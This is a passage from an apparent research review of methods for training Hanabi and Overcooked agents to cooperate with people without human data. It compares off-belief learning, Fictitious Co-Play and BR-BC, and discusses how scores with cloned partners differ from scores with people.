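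Off-belief learning may do well because some Hanabi conventions are not very arbitrary. An agent that takes hints literally will still tend to give hints about useful cards. An agent at the next level can then learn that a colour hint usually marks a playable card, which is also the convention people use most. In Fukushima and Puphal's analysis, plays made right after a colour hint account for about 75% of the level-5 agent's total gap. The finesse does not emerge in the same way, and an agent cannot work out a fully arbitrary convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, by reasoning from the rules.

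Fictitious Co-Play instead trains one agent to work with many different self-play agents, including earlier and less skilled versions of them, so that it learns to adapt to its partner. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found that the agent scored higher with people in Overcooked than self-play agents and agents trained with a clone did, and that people preferred it as a partner. This is the best evidence from play with people that human data can be unnecessary.

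The method's result may be weaker in Hanabi because misunderstandings are harder to correct there. An Overcooked player can see which way a partner is walking and step aside, whereas a Hanabi player who has misread a hint may find out only after losing a life. The Hanabi version also trained with agents from just 36 self-play runs. If none of those agents used human-like hints, the agent being trained had no chance to learn how to respond to such hints.

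### Scores with clones and scores with people

Most of these comparisons use cloned partners, because tests with people are slow and expensive. Scores with clones can be misleading, though. Hu, Wu and colleagues' BR-BC agent averaged 23.2 points with the clone it had trained with, but only 16.7 with the 56 people in the first test. The experts in that test averaged 16.9 with the agent in a single anonymous game, while a separate group of experts who played with it repeatedly averaged 21.2. The two groups played under different conditions, but part of the difference may have come from people learning how the agent behaved.

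The score also depends on whose games the partner copies. Hu, Wu and colleagues report that earlier methods without human data, including off-belief learning, averaged about 16 points with a clone similar to the one they used, compared with about 23 for BR-BC and piKL3. On AH2AC2, off-belief learning scored 21.0. The AH2AC2 proxies come from players who averaged about 23 points and follow written conventions, while the BoardGameArena players averaged 15.88. The proxies are also more reliable than a plain clone, so part of the difference may come from the partner making fewer mistakes.

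Cloned partners are probably good enough to detect a serious mismatch. In Overcooked, self-play agents do poorly with both clones and people, though the difference is smaller with people. A clone's ranking of two agents that score within a point or two of each other is much less trustworthy. If the clone has lost a rare convention such as the finesse, an agent that doesn't understand that convention may not score any lower with it.

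Nobody has published a test of the AH2AC2 proxies with people, and the benchmark paper lists this as future work. It would be useful to have people play with every agent in the table above and compare the resulting ranking with the table's. Researchers could also ask the participants which agents they would choose to play with again. Siu and colleagues (2021) found that people preferred rule-based Hanabi agents to agents trained by reinforcement learning, although both scored about the same.
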